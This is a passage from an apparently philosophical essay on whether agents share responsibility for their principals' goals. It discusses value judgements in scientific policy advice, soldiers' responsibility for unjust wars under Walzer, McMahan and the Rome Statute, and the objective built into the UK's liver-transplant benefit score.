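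This is the clearest form of the separation view, in which scientists answer for the probabilities and their clients answer for what they do with them. Rudner had anticipated this view and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.15 must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15, so she still has to decide whether her evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough.

Jeffrey replied that she need not accept this hypothesis either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he admitted others. The view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since electrodynamics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. Jeffrey thought these difficulties might defeat his proposal, but he denied that they could save Rudner's picture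 of science.

Jeffrey's reply is fairly convincing about private belief. A woman can be 15% confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. But an adviser has to put something in a report. Suppose one reasonable analysis of the pesticide data gives 0.15 and another gives 0.05. A minister with a ratio of 9 will ban the pesticide if he sees the first number and leave it on sale if he sees the second, so an adviser who reports only one takes a risk on other people's behalf. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion partly by appealing to this difference between private and public decisions.

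### Choices inside the research

From 2000 on, Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in a series of works, including *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, and applied it to choices that researchers make long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) picks out three of the choices she describes. Researchers have to set a level of statistical significance, decide how to read ambiguous data, and choose a model of what happens at low doses.

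The choice of model can greatly change the estimated risk. In a *linear* model, the risk falls in proportion to the dose, so even a tiny dose does some harm. In a *threshold* model, a small enough dose does none. Suppose a large dose gives cancer to 10% of those who receive it, and the public is exposed to a thousandth of that dose. The linear model implies a risk of 0.01%, or 6,000 cases in a country of 60 million people. The threshold model may imply no cases at all. If the evidence from high doses fits both models, a researcher who picks one is also choosing between the risk of closing useful factories unnecessarily and the risk of leaving people exposed to a poison. The weight λ in monetary policy and the time horizon in a formula for allocating livers also look like technical settings, but choosing them involves value judgements.

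A minister who receives only a final probability can't undo these choices, because they have already affected the number. He could follow Jeffrey's advice exactly and still rely on values he never saw.

Betz thinks Douglas's argument is stronger than Rudner's. Rudner claimed that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, but a scientist could choose between the two dioxin models by rolling a die, and it is hard to say which moral view she would rely on in doing so. Douglas claims that a scientist *ought* to make a moral judgement here, since people will act on what she reports and may suffer if she is wrong. On that view, rolling a die would be reckless. A researcher who picks a model also meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility, even if she is only an adviser.

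### Hedged findings

Betz nevertheless defends the *value-free ideal*, according to which scientists should not rest their findings on moral or political values. One of his reasons, which is close to Christiano's, is that democratic institutions rather than a handful of experts should set a society's goals.

He argues that Douglas's choices are unavoidable only if advisers must give plain answers, such as "dioxins cause cancer". They could report the results of both models, saying that current exposure will cause between zero and 6,000 cases. They could call an effect possible without saying how probable it is. Or they could make the finding conditional, saying that there will be 6,000 cases if the linear model is right. Jeffrey had asked for a probability every time, but scientists may have no good basis for giving one.

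Douglas had foreseen this defence. A statement of uncertainty can itself be mistaken, and she argues that treating the remaining doubt as unimportant is a moral judgement that the consequences of error would be tolerable. Betz answers that advisers can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. No minister needs to weigh the consequences of error before relying on the claim that Africa is larger than Australia, for example, even though a determined sceptic might doubt it.

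Some hedged claims are that safe, but advisers often have to make a claim less useful to make it safer. They can be certain that dioxins will cause between 0 and 60 million cases of cancer in a country of 60 million, but no minister could use that range. A range of 0 to 6,000 would be more useful, but it is safe only if the advisers have not overlooked a serious model that predicts more cases. They have to decide when they have considered enough models, which is again Rudner's question of how much evidence is sufficient.

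Betz's example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. He reads its guidance as telling authors to make a weaker kind of statement when the evidence does not support a stronger one. If experts cannot agree on probabilities for a quantity, the authors give a range, and if experts cannot agree on a range, the authors give an order of magnitude. A reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the criticism still applies to the panel's work, even on a refined version of his argument.

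Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, though the philosopher Matthew Brown points out that the consensus is not complete. The two sides disagree less about what advisers should do. Betz observes that Douglas herself recommends making findings conditional on stated values. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, holds that social choices are society's to make, and proposes that advisers identify social values as separate premises or as commissions. The pesticide adviser could do this by giving the minister both rows of the table. The minister would then choose the ratio himself, though her 0.15 would still depend on some judgements.

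He would also take on some inductive risk himself. Moore (2020) points out in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* that anyone who defers to an expert accepts the chance that the expert is wrong, and that whether to accept that chance depends partly on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be.

### Revising the end after seeing the means

So far the minister has known that he wants healthy farm workers and productive farms, and has lacked only a ratio. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people often cannot judge a goal until they know what reaching it would involve. A couple who have always wanted to live in the country may change their minds when they learn that it requires driving three hours a day. This fact about the means gives them a reason to want something else.

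Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, describe Dewey's method of inquiry in five steps:

1. People notice that something is wrong.
2. They analyse the problem and say what a solution would have to achieve.
3. They propose means.
4. They work out what those means would do, including the side effects, and reconsider the means and, if necessary, the goal.
5. After acting, they look at what actually happened and reconsider both again.

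The fourth step is incompatible with treating the end as settled and asking only how well the means serve it. For Dewey, an objective alone cannot justify its means, because the means may damage other things that people value.

Ottmar Edenhofer, who helped write the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, and Martin Kowarsch apply this to climate policy, asking how a scientific assessment can be relevant to policy without prescribing it. One common answer is the separation view, in which politicians set the objective and scientists give neutral advice on how to meet it. They object that this leaves scientists with nothing to say about whether the objective is good. They also object that it doesn't keep values out of the research, since words like "efficiency", "risk" and "vulnerability" evaluate things as well as describe them.

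In Edenhofer and Kowarsch's hypothetical example, governments want to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. They tax carbon and subsidise renewable energy, and the cheapest plan includes a lot of *bioenergy*, which is energy from crops and other plant material. Growing so much of it changes land use, which can release greenhouse gases and undermine the target. It may also raise food prices, though burning less fossil fuel makes the air cleaner. The governments had not listed food or clean air among their objectives. Now they have to add food security, weigh it against the other objectives, and perhaps revise the 2°C limit. Edenhofer and Kowarsch claim only that an assessment must be able to question the real limit, not that the limit is wrong.

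*A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, proposes that advisers work like mapmakers. An assessment would set out several pathways, each combining objectives with the means of reaching them, and describe how each would affect everything people have reason to care about. If an option would have strong adverse effects, advisers would re-examine the policy goal as well as the means. Governments would still choose the pathway.

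Advisers cannot draw this map alone, since researchers rarely know every objective that matters or every possible means. Dewey compared the citizen to a man whose shoe pinches, who knows best where it hurts even though the shoemaker may know best how to repair it. Moore describes how officials from Britain's agriculture ministry failed to recognise what local farmers knew when considering how Chernobyl fallout would affect sheep in Cumbria. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve affected people from the start, while advisers are still deciding what the problem is.

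Edenhofer and Kowarsch write that the IPCC's Working Group III uses their model "to some extent". They offer no test of whether governments decide better as a result, and they concede that the work is difficult and uncertain. Discovering a side effect gives governments another objective to weigh, but Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that it does not determine how much weight that objective should get. To decide that, they say, a society needs fair democratic procedures and a *social welfare function*, a formula for combining different people's gains and losses.

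Advisers who map out policy options also have to leave some out. Six policies with five possible settings each can be combined in 15,625 ways, and no government will read about more than a few. By choosing which few to present, advisers can strongly influence the decision even if they recommend none of them.

Choosing which evidence to admit also involves value judgements. Hilligardt's *Science as Public Service* describes a disagreement between two philosophers about this choice. Stephen John wants bodies such as the IPCC to keep one fixed, high standard of evidence so that people will trust their reports. Ahmad Elabbar objects that some regions, especially in the Global South, have much less data, so a uniform standard can disadvantage them on matters as basic as human rights. He thinks the IPCC should vary the standard in such cases.

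Dewey's method also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. If goals may change after the results are known, a government that misses its climate target can claim, sometimes truthfully, to have learned that cheap food matters more. A parliament could guard against abuse by requiring the government to announce and justify the new goal before anyone measures performance against it, and by continuing to publish results for the old one.

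### Whose values should fill the gaps

An adviser can ask the minister about a few important choices, but a large study involves far too many to ask about them all. The adviser needs some idea of whose values to use for the rest.

Philip Kitcher and Andrew Schroeder, among others, say the adviser should use the public's values. Kitcher wants well-informed public deliberation to determine those values, and suggests *deliberative polling*, in which a sample of citizens discuss an issue before giving their views. On this approach, the adviser treats the public as her principal and its values as her instructions. If she privately thinks a missed harm is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, but an informed public would choose a ratio of 9, she uses 9.

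But the public might care little about illness among farm workers because most of them are migrants. Schroeder recognises the problem of callous public values and, in a limited range of cases, allows a scientist to set aside values she finds morally unacceptable. This seems right, though it means that she must judge which of her principal's values are unacceptable. Hilligardt mentions the further worries that political criteria may make the research worse, that findings that rest on one country's values may be hard to use in another, and that minorities may lose out if majority values guide all of science.

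Her own proposal is to think of publicly funded scientists as a kind of civil servant. Scientists do more than report facts, just as Luther Gulick's officials did more than carry out policy. To show how much officials decide, she uses an example from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. A disability programme in the United States covered people whose medical condition made them unable to work, which left out anyone who could work in theory but whose condition gave them no real chance of finding a job. After criticism, Congress told administrators to be "realistic" about disability without turning it into unemployment. The looser wording left officials to specify what the programme was for, and Zacka thinks it allowed a fairer service.

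Hilligardt concludes that scientific institutions need democratic legitimacy, but that the public does not need to approve each judgement made inside them. A scientist may go against the public's expressed views if her institution's role and principles justify it. Hilligardt draws these principles from Pierre Rosanvallon, who expects public bodies to be impartial, and Joseph Heath, who expects civil servants to uphold efficiency, equality and liberty. Hilligardt would use them mainly to exclude clear injustices, and leave finer balances to politics. Within those limits, an institution's rules, its professional norms and its members' sense of their role would guide everyday decisions.

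She acknowledges that people disagree about the principles and how to apply them, so officials may present a contested opinion as a neutral principle. She also cites the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, who argues that good results are not enough to make an official's decisions legitimate. For Cordelli, laws and policies lose democratic legitimacy if citizens have no adequate part in the procedures that produce them.

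In the pesticide case, under a principle of equality, the adviser could not count a migrant's illness for less than a citizen's, whatever the public thought. The principle would not settle whether a missed harm is three times or nine times as bad as a needless ban. On Hilligardt's account, that ratio is a political choice, so the adviser should ask the minister. If he will not choose and still demands a yes or a no, she has to pick a ratio herself, like the lawyer whose client would not say what his defence was for. She then shares responsibility for the choice and must tell the minister plainly which ratio she used, so that he or parliament can overrule it.

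## Soldiers: answering for conduct in war but not for the war

Under international criminal law, leaders answer for starting a war and soldiers answer only for how they fight it, so soldiers do not have to judge the war itself. This is close to the separation view. A scientific adviser who objects to a minister's policy can usually resign, but a soldier who objects to a war may go to prison, and Iraqi conscripts who deserted during the two Gulf Wars faced the death penalty.

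Suppose a president invades a neighbouring country to seize its oilfields. A corporal in the invading army shoots three enemy soldiers in battle on Monday and a prisoner on Tuesday. A court could try the corporal for killing the prisoner, which is a war crime, but not for killing the soldiers, even though they were only defending their country. The president could stand trial for the invasion.

At a conference in Kampala in 2010, the member states of the International Criminal Court (ICC) agreed to define the crime of *aggression* in Article 8 bis of the court's governing treaty, the Rome Statute. The crime consists of planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression. crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression* explains that only the most serious illegal uses of force count. The accused must also have been "in a position effectively to exercise control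 over or to direct" the state's political or military action. The ILA American Branch (2011), a body of international lawyers, therefore calls aggression solely a "leadership crime". The conference added the same limit to the statute's general article on individual responsibility, so a prosecutor cannot charge an ordinary soldier with helping a leader commit the crime.

Anyone can commit a war crime, whatever their rank. If the corporal's captain ordered him to shoot the prisoner, Article 33 of the *Rome Statute* (reprinted by Public.Law) excuses him only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot a bound prisoner almost certainly would be too, but an order to shell a building that the captain says is an ammunition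 store might not be. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, stresses that a superior's order can excuse a crime in a few circumstances but never justifies it.

Even this narrow excuse was controversial. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, some negotiators in Rome denied that orders could ever excuse an international crime, and the ICC first discussed the defence in the *Al Hassan* judgment, which spends three pages on it. Article 33 also departs from the separation view, because the corporal may have to answer for a means his captain chose.

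### The High Command judgment

The leadership limit goes back to 1947–48, when an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and thirteen other senior German officers on charges that included starting and waging aggressive wars. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reproduces much of the judgment.

The judges reasoned that a war carries out a national policy, and that the war's purpose determines whether it is lawful. They therefore confined the crime to people who took part "at the policy level". They had to draw a line between criminal and excusable participation somewhere between Hitler and the common soldier. An officer's participation could be criminal only if he knew that an aggressive war was intended and was in a position to "shape or influence" the policy. Such an officer was guilty if he used his position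 to further the war or failed to use it, but not if he did what he could to hinder the war.

The judges acquitted every defendant of aggression, whatever his rank, because none had been on the policy level. An officer could plan a campaign and lead an army across a border on orders without committing aggression. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials* records that the tribunal still found eleven of the men guilty of other crimes. Two went free, and one had killed himself during the trial. Article 8 bis seems even narrower than the tribunal's wording, since a general may influence a policy that he does not direct.

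The judges wrote that refusing to carry out Hitler's wars would have been "the honourable and righteous thing to do", whereas Max Weber's official keeps his honour by obeying once he has objected. They called these men's failure to refuse morally blameworthy, but found no agreement among nations that made it a crime.

The judges were stricter about the war crimes. They rejected superior orders as a defence because accepting it would have made Hitler the only guilty person. Fear of future punishment did not count as duress. A defendant had to show physical danger so immediate that a reasonable man in his place would have lost the freedom to choose. However, a soldier could assume within certain limits that his orders were lawful, because an army cannot function if every subordinate checks them.

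### Walzer's case for equality

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer defends a moral version of this legal division. He treats the justice of a war and the justice of the fighting as logically independent, so soldiers can fight a just war unjustly or an unjust war by the rules. He argues that soldiers on both sides have "an equal right to kill" each other and that neither side may attack civilians, a position he calls the *moral equality of soldiers*.

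Walzer starts from the idea that nobody may attack a person who threatens no one. A soldier gives up that protection by bearing arms, even if he has done nothing wrong, because he becomes a danger to others. On Monday the corporal and the defenders were dangerous to each other, so each side was allowed to shoot at the other. The same principle protects the baker in the next village, who threatens nobody.

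Walzer agrees that aggression is a crime, but he concludes that soldiers are not responsible for the war itself and that "their war is not their crime". He contrasts them with a bank robber, who is a murderer if he shoots a guard reaching for his gun, even though the guard was dangerous to him. The robber did not have to rob the bank, whereas a soldier's government drafts him, lies to him and appeals to his patriotism, and he may have no good way to check what it tells him.

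Jeff McMahan, Walzer's main critic, sets out an argument about institutions that strengthens this case, though he goes on to reject it. A country needs an army, and an army cannot practically hold a vote before each campaign. It may make sense to leave the decision to people who see the intelligence reports and can be held accountable for a mistake, and to ask everyone else to do their jobs. Judges and prison officers work under a similar arrangement, since a legal system could not function if they enforced only the laws they agreed with.

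Holding both armies to the same rules also helps to restrain them. Nearly every army believes its cause is just, so if the rules allowed the just side to do more, both sides would claim the extra permissions.

### McMahan's argument

McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, argues that soldiers on an unjust side generally do wrong by fighting at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

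1. People who resist a wrongful attack by proper means keep their right not to be killed.
2. Killing someone who has kept that right requires a justification.
3. The fact that a killing helps to achieve a wrongful end cannot justify it.
4. A soldier who kills defenders to advance an unjust invasion therefore acts wrongly, even if he obeys every rule about how to fight.
5. If he also knows what the invasion is for and is free to refuse, he has no excuse.

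Walzer has to deny premise 1 because he thinks the defenders lose their right by becoming dangerous. McMahan replies that in ordinary self-defence, a villain who attacks you does not gain a right to kill you when you fight back and become a threat to him. Walzer accepts this about the bank robber. The pressures on a soldier may make him less blameworthy than the robber, but they do not remove the rights of the people he shoots.

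Walzer's criterion also gives strange results at the start of a war. Soldiers asleep in their barracks, in a country with no plans to fight, threaten nobody, so an invader who bombs them has attacked people who are still protected from attack. Walzer could answer that these soldiers are dangerous because they would fight if attacked, but many civilians would too. If he grants instead that the surprise attack is wrong, it seems that an invader could make his attack permissible by warning the defenders in time for them to pick up their guns.

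Premise 3 conflicts with the usual understanding of *proportionality*, the rule that the harm an attack causes must not be excessive in relation to the good it does. On the orthodox view, the good is the attack's contribution to victory, so this is fixed-objective evaluation with victory as the objective. Suppose the corporal's unit can capture a bridge by killing ten defenders, which would end the campaign a week sooner. An assessor who takes victory as settled may find the attack proportionate. McMahan objects that nobody can weigh ten deaths against victory without knowing what the victory is worth, and that stealing the oilfields a week sooner is not a good that could outweigh those deaths.

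He allows one exception. Invaders may use force to stop defenders who are about to massacre civilians, if the invaders' own surrender would not prevent the massacre. Preventing a massacre is a just aim even for people whose war is unjust, but no invasion could consist mainly of such acts.

Walzer also points out that there are rules of war but no rules of robbery, which might suggest that fighting by the rules is permissible. McMahan answers that rules can limit a wrong without making it right. He heard an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose mother was on a boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s when bandits boarded it. Their principles let them take only half of anyone's property, so they robbed her of one ring instead of two and let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring.

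### Ignorance and duress

The corporal may have believed his president's story that the neighbour was about to attack. A *justification* would show that he was right to shoot, while an *excuse* would show only that he deserves less blame or none. McMahan thinks ignorance and duress are usually excuses. If the corporal is only excused, he has to stop shooting once he learns the truth.

Some philosophers hold that a reasonable belief can justify an act even if the belief is false. McMahan grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks it would cover only a minority of soldiers on unjust sides. How carefully a person should check his beliefs depends on how he will act on them, and a soldier will kill strangers. He also has reason to expect that his cause may be unjust. If seven wars in ten have one just side and the other three have none, only seven sides in twenty are just, so a soldier who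 knew nothing else should put the chance that his side is just at 35%.

How sure the soldier needs to be depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as it did with the pesticide ban. If *b* is how bad it is to fight in an unjust war and *a* is how bad it is to stay out of a just one, he should fight only if the probability that his war is just is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). He needs to be more than 80% sure if fighting wrongly is four times as bad as refusing wrongly, and more than 60% sure if it is one and a half times as bad. *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants* (McMahan, 2007) argues that the moral risk favours refusal when soldiers are uncertain. In these terms, McMahan thinks *b* is much larger than *a*.

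Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, thinks McMahan exaggerates the difference. A soldier who stays out of a just war may fail people he has a duty to protect, including his family and fellow citizens. Lazar also thinks it is unrealistic to expect much certainty from soldiers. A government may have secretly provoked the enemy or be hiding what it knows about the chances of success. Experts disagree about the moral principles, so a nineteen-year-old soldier can hardly be expected to settle them. If his teachers, officers and neighbours all believe in the moral equality of soldiers, it is also hard to call him negligent for not investigating the war.

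These are good reasons to excuse many soldiers, perhaps more than McMahan would. But they don't show that soldiers on both sides are moral equals, as Walzer holds. Lazar doesn't claim that they do, and he finds McMahan's criticism of Walzer's view persuasive.

### Obeying a mistaken order

David Estlund argued in 2007 that soldiers can have a duty to obey, and not just an excuse for obeying, if their country has a sound political process for deciding whether to fight. The duty can hold even when the decision is an honest mistake. He compares the soldier to a prison officer who thinks the jury convicted an innocent man. If the trial was fair, the officer should not unlock the cell. The court's authority comes from the quality of its procedure, and it would have little authority if every official could overrule it.

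*The Weight of Authority in War* (Estlund 2025) presents a sharper form of the problem. There may be some unjust wars that everyone should hope succeed. If so, everyone should also hope that the commanders have obedient soldiers, including those who disagree with the war. But the deaths are still wrongful, so it is hard to see how the soldiers who cause them could be doing as they should.

Even if Estlund is right, his argument does not vindicate Walzer, because it protects only soldiers whose government decides carefully and in good faith. It does not protect the corporal, whose president simply wanted oil. Lefkowitz (2010), in *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice*, argues that Estlund's theory also leaves room for soldiers to assess the justice of a war for themselves. An agent's duty to accept the end thus depends on how the principal chose it, and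 the agent needs some way to judge how that choice was made.

McMahan accepts that an official may sometimes have to enforce an unjust law for the sake of a just legal system. But he denies that any institution can make it permissible to execute a man whom the executioner knows to be innocent, and he thinks the same is true of killing people who are defending themselves against an unjust war. He argues that if a country's institutions go wrong, the people who run and benefit from them should suffer the consequences, not foreigners.

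The analogy with prison is weakest on this point. A wrongly convicted man belongs to the society whose courts convicted him, and those courts have also protected him. The defenders of the oilfields never had a vote in the invading country or any benefit from its parliament. A fair procedure in that country may give its own citizens a reason to accept a bad result, but it is hard to see why the defenders should.

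Massimo Renzo takes a more cautious position in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2018). He holds that soldiers of a legitimate state acting in good faith have a *pro tanto* duty to obey, which counts in favour of fighting but can be outweighed when the war is unjust. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that neither Renzo nor Estlund adequately distinguishes the seriously wrong orders that bind a soldier from those that do not.

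Another practical worry is that armies would fall apart if soldiers could refuse to fight. McMahan replies that governments can easily persuade people that a war is just, so refusals would mostly obstruct unjust wars. Lazar is less confident. Even the Second World War required conscription, and he thinks that if everyone waited for certainty, some wars that are just but not obviously so would go unfought.

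### Who may be attacked

McMahan also has to explain whom the defenders may kill. In his theory, a person becomes *liable* to attack, meaning that an attack would not wrong him, if he is responsible for an unjust threat. He uses "responsible" in an unusually weak sense. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is responsible in this sense for the danger to a pedestrian, even if she is not to blame, because she chose to do something she knew carried a risk.

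Lazar argues that McMahan's theory makes either too few people liable or too many. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft, so most of the crew contribute to an attack by cooking, cleaning or doing repairs. One much-cited study claimed that only 15 to 25% of Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so, though other researchers have criticised its methods. Many soldiers also have good excuses. If liability requires a large contribution or real blame, many of these people are not liable. Since the defenders cannot tell which, they cannot fight without killing people they have no right to kill, and the theory would lead to pacifism in practice.

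If a small contribution to the war is enough to make someone liable to attack, the defenders can fight, but it becomes hard to protect civilians because most adults in a modern state would also be liable. Taxpayers pay for the shells, voters support the government, and a mathematics teacher may have taught a gunner the skills he needs to aim.

McMahan answers that liability comes in degrees. He thinks that in the 1991 war against Iraq, the coalition could justifiably use more force against the well-paid volunteers of the Republican Guard than against conscripts whom the regime had sent to the desert under threat. He also thinks most civilians bear so little responsibility that killing them would be disproportionate, and that it would do little to stop the war. Lazar accuses him of a double standard. McMahan counts the importance of winning as a reason why slight responsibility is enough to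 make a reluctant conscript liable to be killed, but he does not mention it when he discusses taxpayers.

The objection is serious for McMahan's theory of self-defence but does less damage to his claim that soldiers can be responsible for the wars they fight. A person can be responsible for a war without being a legitimate target. The carrier's cook, the taxpayer and the corporal may all share responsibility for the invasion, to different degrees, even if it would be wrong to shoot some of them.

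### Why the law should stay neutral

McMahan does not want courts to punish soldiers merely for joining an unjust war. No court could give a whole army fair trials, and the victors would declare their own war just and take revenge on the losers. Soldiers who expected prison might also refuse to surrender, which would prolong the war. He therefore thinks the law should punish soldiers only for breaking rules that bind both sides equally.

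He would also keep the legal ban on attacking civilians, although he thinks a few civilians could be liable. His example is the executives of the United Fruit Company, who in 1954 persuaded the American government to organise a coup in Guatemala and got back land that the elected government had nationalised. He considers them at least as responsible for the deaths as the soldiers who carried out the coup. But almost all soldiers believe in their cause, so if the law let them kill guilty civilians, they would kill many innocent ones.

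The leadership limit is easier to defend on this basis than as a moral theory, because lawmakers can design a rule of accountability for its effects without settling who is morally responsible. Walzer doubts that people will obey limits in war just because they are useful. McMahan offers poison gas as a counterexample, since armies mostly avoid it even though it may be no worse in itself than artillery. But he admits that he does not know what to say if soldiers will obey only the rules they take to be the real morality of war. He thinks the moral standard still applies to the individual conscience, so a soldier should refuse to fight unless he can be confident that the war is just.

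### What makes an agent responsible for someone else's end

The philosopher Christopher Kutz asks separately whether a soldier was justified in obeying, whether he was obliged to, whether he is culpable, and whether a court could legitimately punish him. The answers can differ. A soldier may be to blame for joining an invasion even if putting him on trial would be a mistake.

The Nuremberg judges and McMahan both considered what a person knew, but the judges also asked whether an officer could have influenced the policy, while McMahan asks whether a soldier could have refused to serve it. A colonel who plans an invasion's supply routes may have no influence over the president and still be free to refuse the work. The judges' test has an advantage for criminal law because few people meet it. McMahan's is the better test of moral responsibility, which depends on control over one's own conduct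 and not over one's superiors.

An agent counts as knowing what they could have found out with effort proportionate to the harm. The colonel has seen that the plans direct troops to the oilfields and not against the enemy's army, so he has good reason to ask why. The corporal may have seen only a road and a bridge, but if he hears an officer joke about the oil, he too has reason to wonder.

How much an agent's contribution matters depends partly on its size and partly on how directly it leads to the harm. McMahan thinks an army medic may treat a wounded man who will go back to an unjust war, much as a civilian doctor may treat a future recruit. But if the medic's purpose is to return the man to battle, he may share some responsibility for what the man does there. It is less clear that being replaceable makes much difference. A prisoner facing a firing squad would die even if any one member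 didn't shoot, but if that fully excused each member, nobody would be responsible for the death.

Freedom to refuse also comes in degrees. A conscript who would be executed for refusing has far more excuse for fighting than a volunteer who would lose his pension, and a person should accept a harsher penalty to avoid killing than to avoid typing a letter. Governments partly determine how harsh the penalty is. If a state lets soldiers decline a particular war without ruining their lives, more of those who fight in it will be answerable for agreeing to fight.

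The president's responsibility does not shrink when the colonel shares it, just as two people who commit a robbery together are each guilty of the whole robbery. The separation view and the lawyer's claim of nonaccountability can both wrongly suggest that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that whatever the principal bears is subtracted from the agent's share. The Nuremberg judges even thought that leaders did a greater wrong by using a mass of soldiers to commit their crime. By the tests of knowledge, contribution and freedom, the colonel who guessed about the oil and kept planning is responsible for the invasion along with the president, although only the president could be charged with aggression.

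## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom: the objective written into an algorithm

A computer program that ranks patients for a transplant may seem to suit the separation view better than any human agent, because it cannot guess the purpose of its work or refuse to do it, as the colonel planning an invasion could. People set the objective, and the program calculates how to maximise it.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) built a legal argument on this division in *Regulating by Robot*. They asked whether American government agencies may let machine learning make official decisions, such as granting a licence or choosing between regulations. A machine learning program finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions or choices. They concluded that agencies can use it under existing law, partly because such programs "do not set their own objective functions". Officials have to write down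 a goal before the program can pursue it.

### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, which cannot write every rule itself and so leaves many decisions to agencies. When someone challenges a statute that delegates decisions in this way, the courts ask whether it contains an *intelligible principle*, a general policy that guides and limits what the agency may do. The test is easy to pass, and courts have upheld statutes that told an agency only to act in the "public interest". According to a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935.

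The comment concerns a case in which the Court could have been stricter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a universal service fund, and a private company helps it calculate what they owe. SCOTUSblog reports that a federal appeals court called the charge a "misbegotten tax". The appeals court thought that Congress might have given the FCC too little guidance, that the FCC might have given the company too much power, and that the combination was unconstitutional in any case. The challengers then asked the Supreme Court to abandon the intelligible-principle test, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

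In June 2025 the Court kept the test and ruled for the FCC, six votes to three. It held that Congress had sufficiently guided the FCC's discretion, and that the FCC had retained all decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice.

Coglianese and Lehr reason that if "act in the public interest" is intelligible, a goal precise enough for a computer must be too. They also consider the objection that handing power to a machine is worse than handing it to a private company. They answer that a program has no interests of its own, and that officials can reject its output, rewrite it or "pull the plug". They compare it to a thermometer, which food safety officials may use to decide how cold to keep fish without delegating anything to it.

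This is probably right as a prediction about American courts, and the FCC ruling supports it. But almost every statute passes the test, so passing it is little evidence of who chose the goal. Coglianese and Lehr first imagine a Congress that authorises machine learning and says what it should optimise. They admit that agencies may be more likely to adopt it under older statutes that never mention it. In that case Congress has asked for something like the public interest, and someone at the agency has to turn the phrase into a formula, which is precise only because the agency, as agent, has specified the end for Congress, its principal.

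British liver allocation is a good test of the broader idea that a stated objective leaves only the means to the algorithm. American constitutional law does not apply, and the algorithm is a fixed statistical formula that people revise from time to time, not a program that keeps learning. People can read every term in the formula, which should make the case easier for Coglianese and Lehr.

### How the score ranks patients

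At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list for a liver, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*. Until 2018, each donated liver went to a transplant centre in the donor's region, where doctors chose a patient by estimated need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body in charge of organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which ranks patients across the country. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the total. Livers from donors who died because their heart stopped still go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the patient.

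The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the NHS considered for the scheme:

- *Need* puts the sickest patients first, so that as few as possible die waiting.
- *Utility* puts first the patients who would live longest after a transplant.
- *Benefit* puts first the patients whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

The NHS chose to allocate livers by benefit rather than by need or utility, and the choice can change which patient ranks first. A very sick man who would probably die soon even with a new liver ranks high on need but low on utility. A woman who could live for years with her own liver may rank high on utility but low on benefit.

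The scheme measures benefit by the *Transplant Benefit Score*. A presentation by NHS Blood and Transplant lists 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor that go into it, including the patient's age and number of tumours and the donor's age and history of diabetes. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes two statistical models that researchers built from the records of past patients. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long the patient would survive after a transplant. The score is the difference over five years:

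score = expected time alive in the next five years with this liver − expected time alive in the next five years without it

The expected time is an average over similar patients. If half of them would die immediately and half would live through all five years, the average is 2.5 years. Because the score depends partly on the donor, a computer recalculates it for each liver. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, but that patient's doctors can still turn the liver down as unsuitable.

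The researchers simulated what would have happened to a separate group of patients if the NHS had ranked them by the first model, the second, or the difference between the two. They chose among these rankings by comparing the resulting deaths on the waiting list and years of life. Someone who cared only about deaths on the list might have used the same simulations to choose a different ranking.

### Counting five years or twenty

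Suppose a liver would suit either of two patients, one aged 30 and the other 62. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the NHS models:

| Expected years alive | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years, with transplant | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Next 5 years, without | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| **Gain within 5 years** | **2.6** | **3.0** |
| Next 20 years, with transplant | 17.0 | 9.5 |
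| Next 20 years, without | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| **Gain within 20 years** | **14.5** | **8.0** |

The number of years the scheme counts determines which patient gets the liver, even though the forecasts for each patient stay the same. The older patient gets it by a margin of about five months if the scheme counts five years, while the younger patient gets it by six and a half years if the scheme counts twenty.

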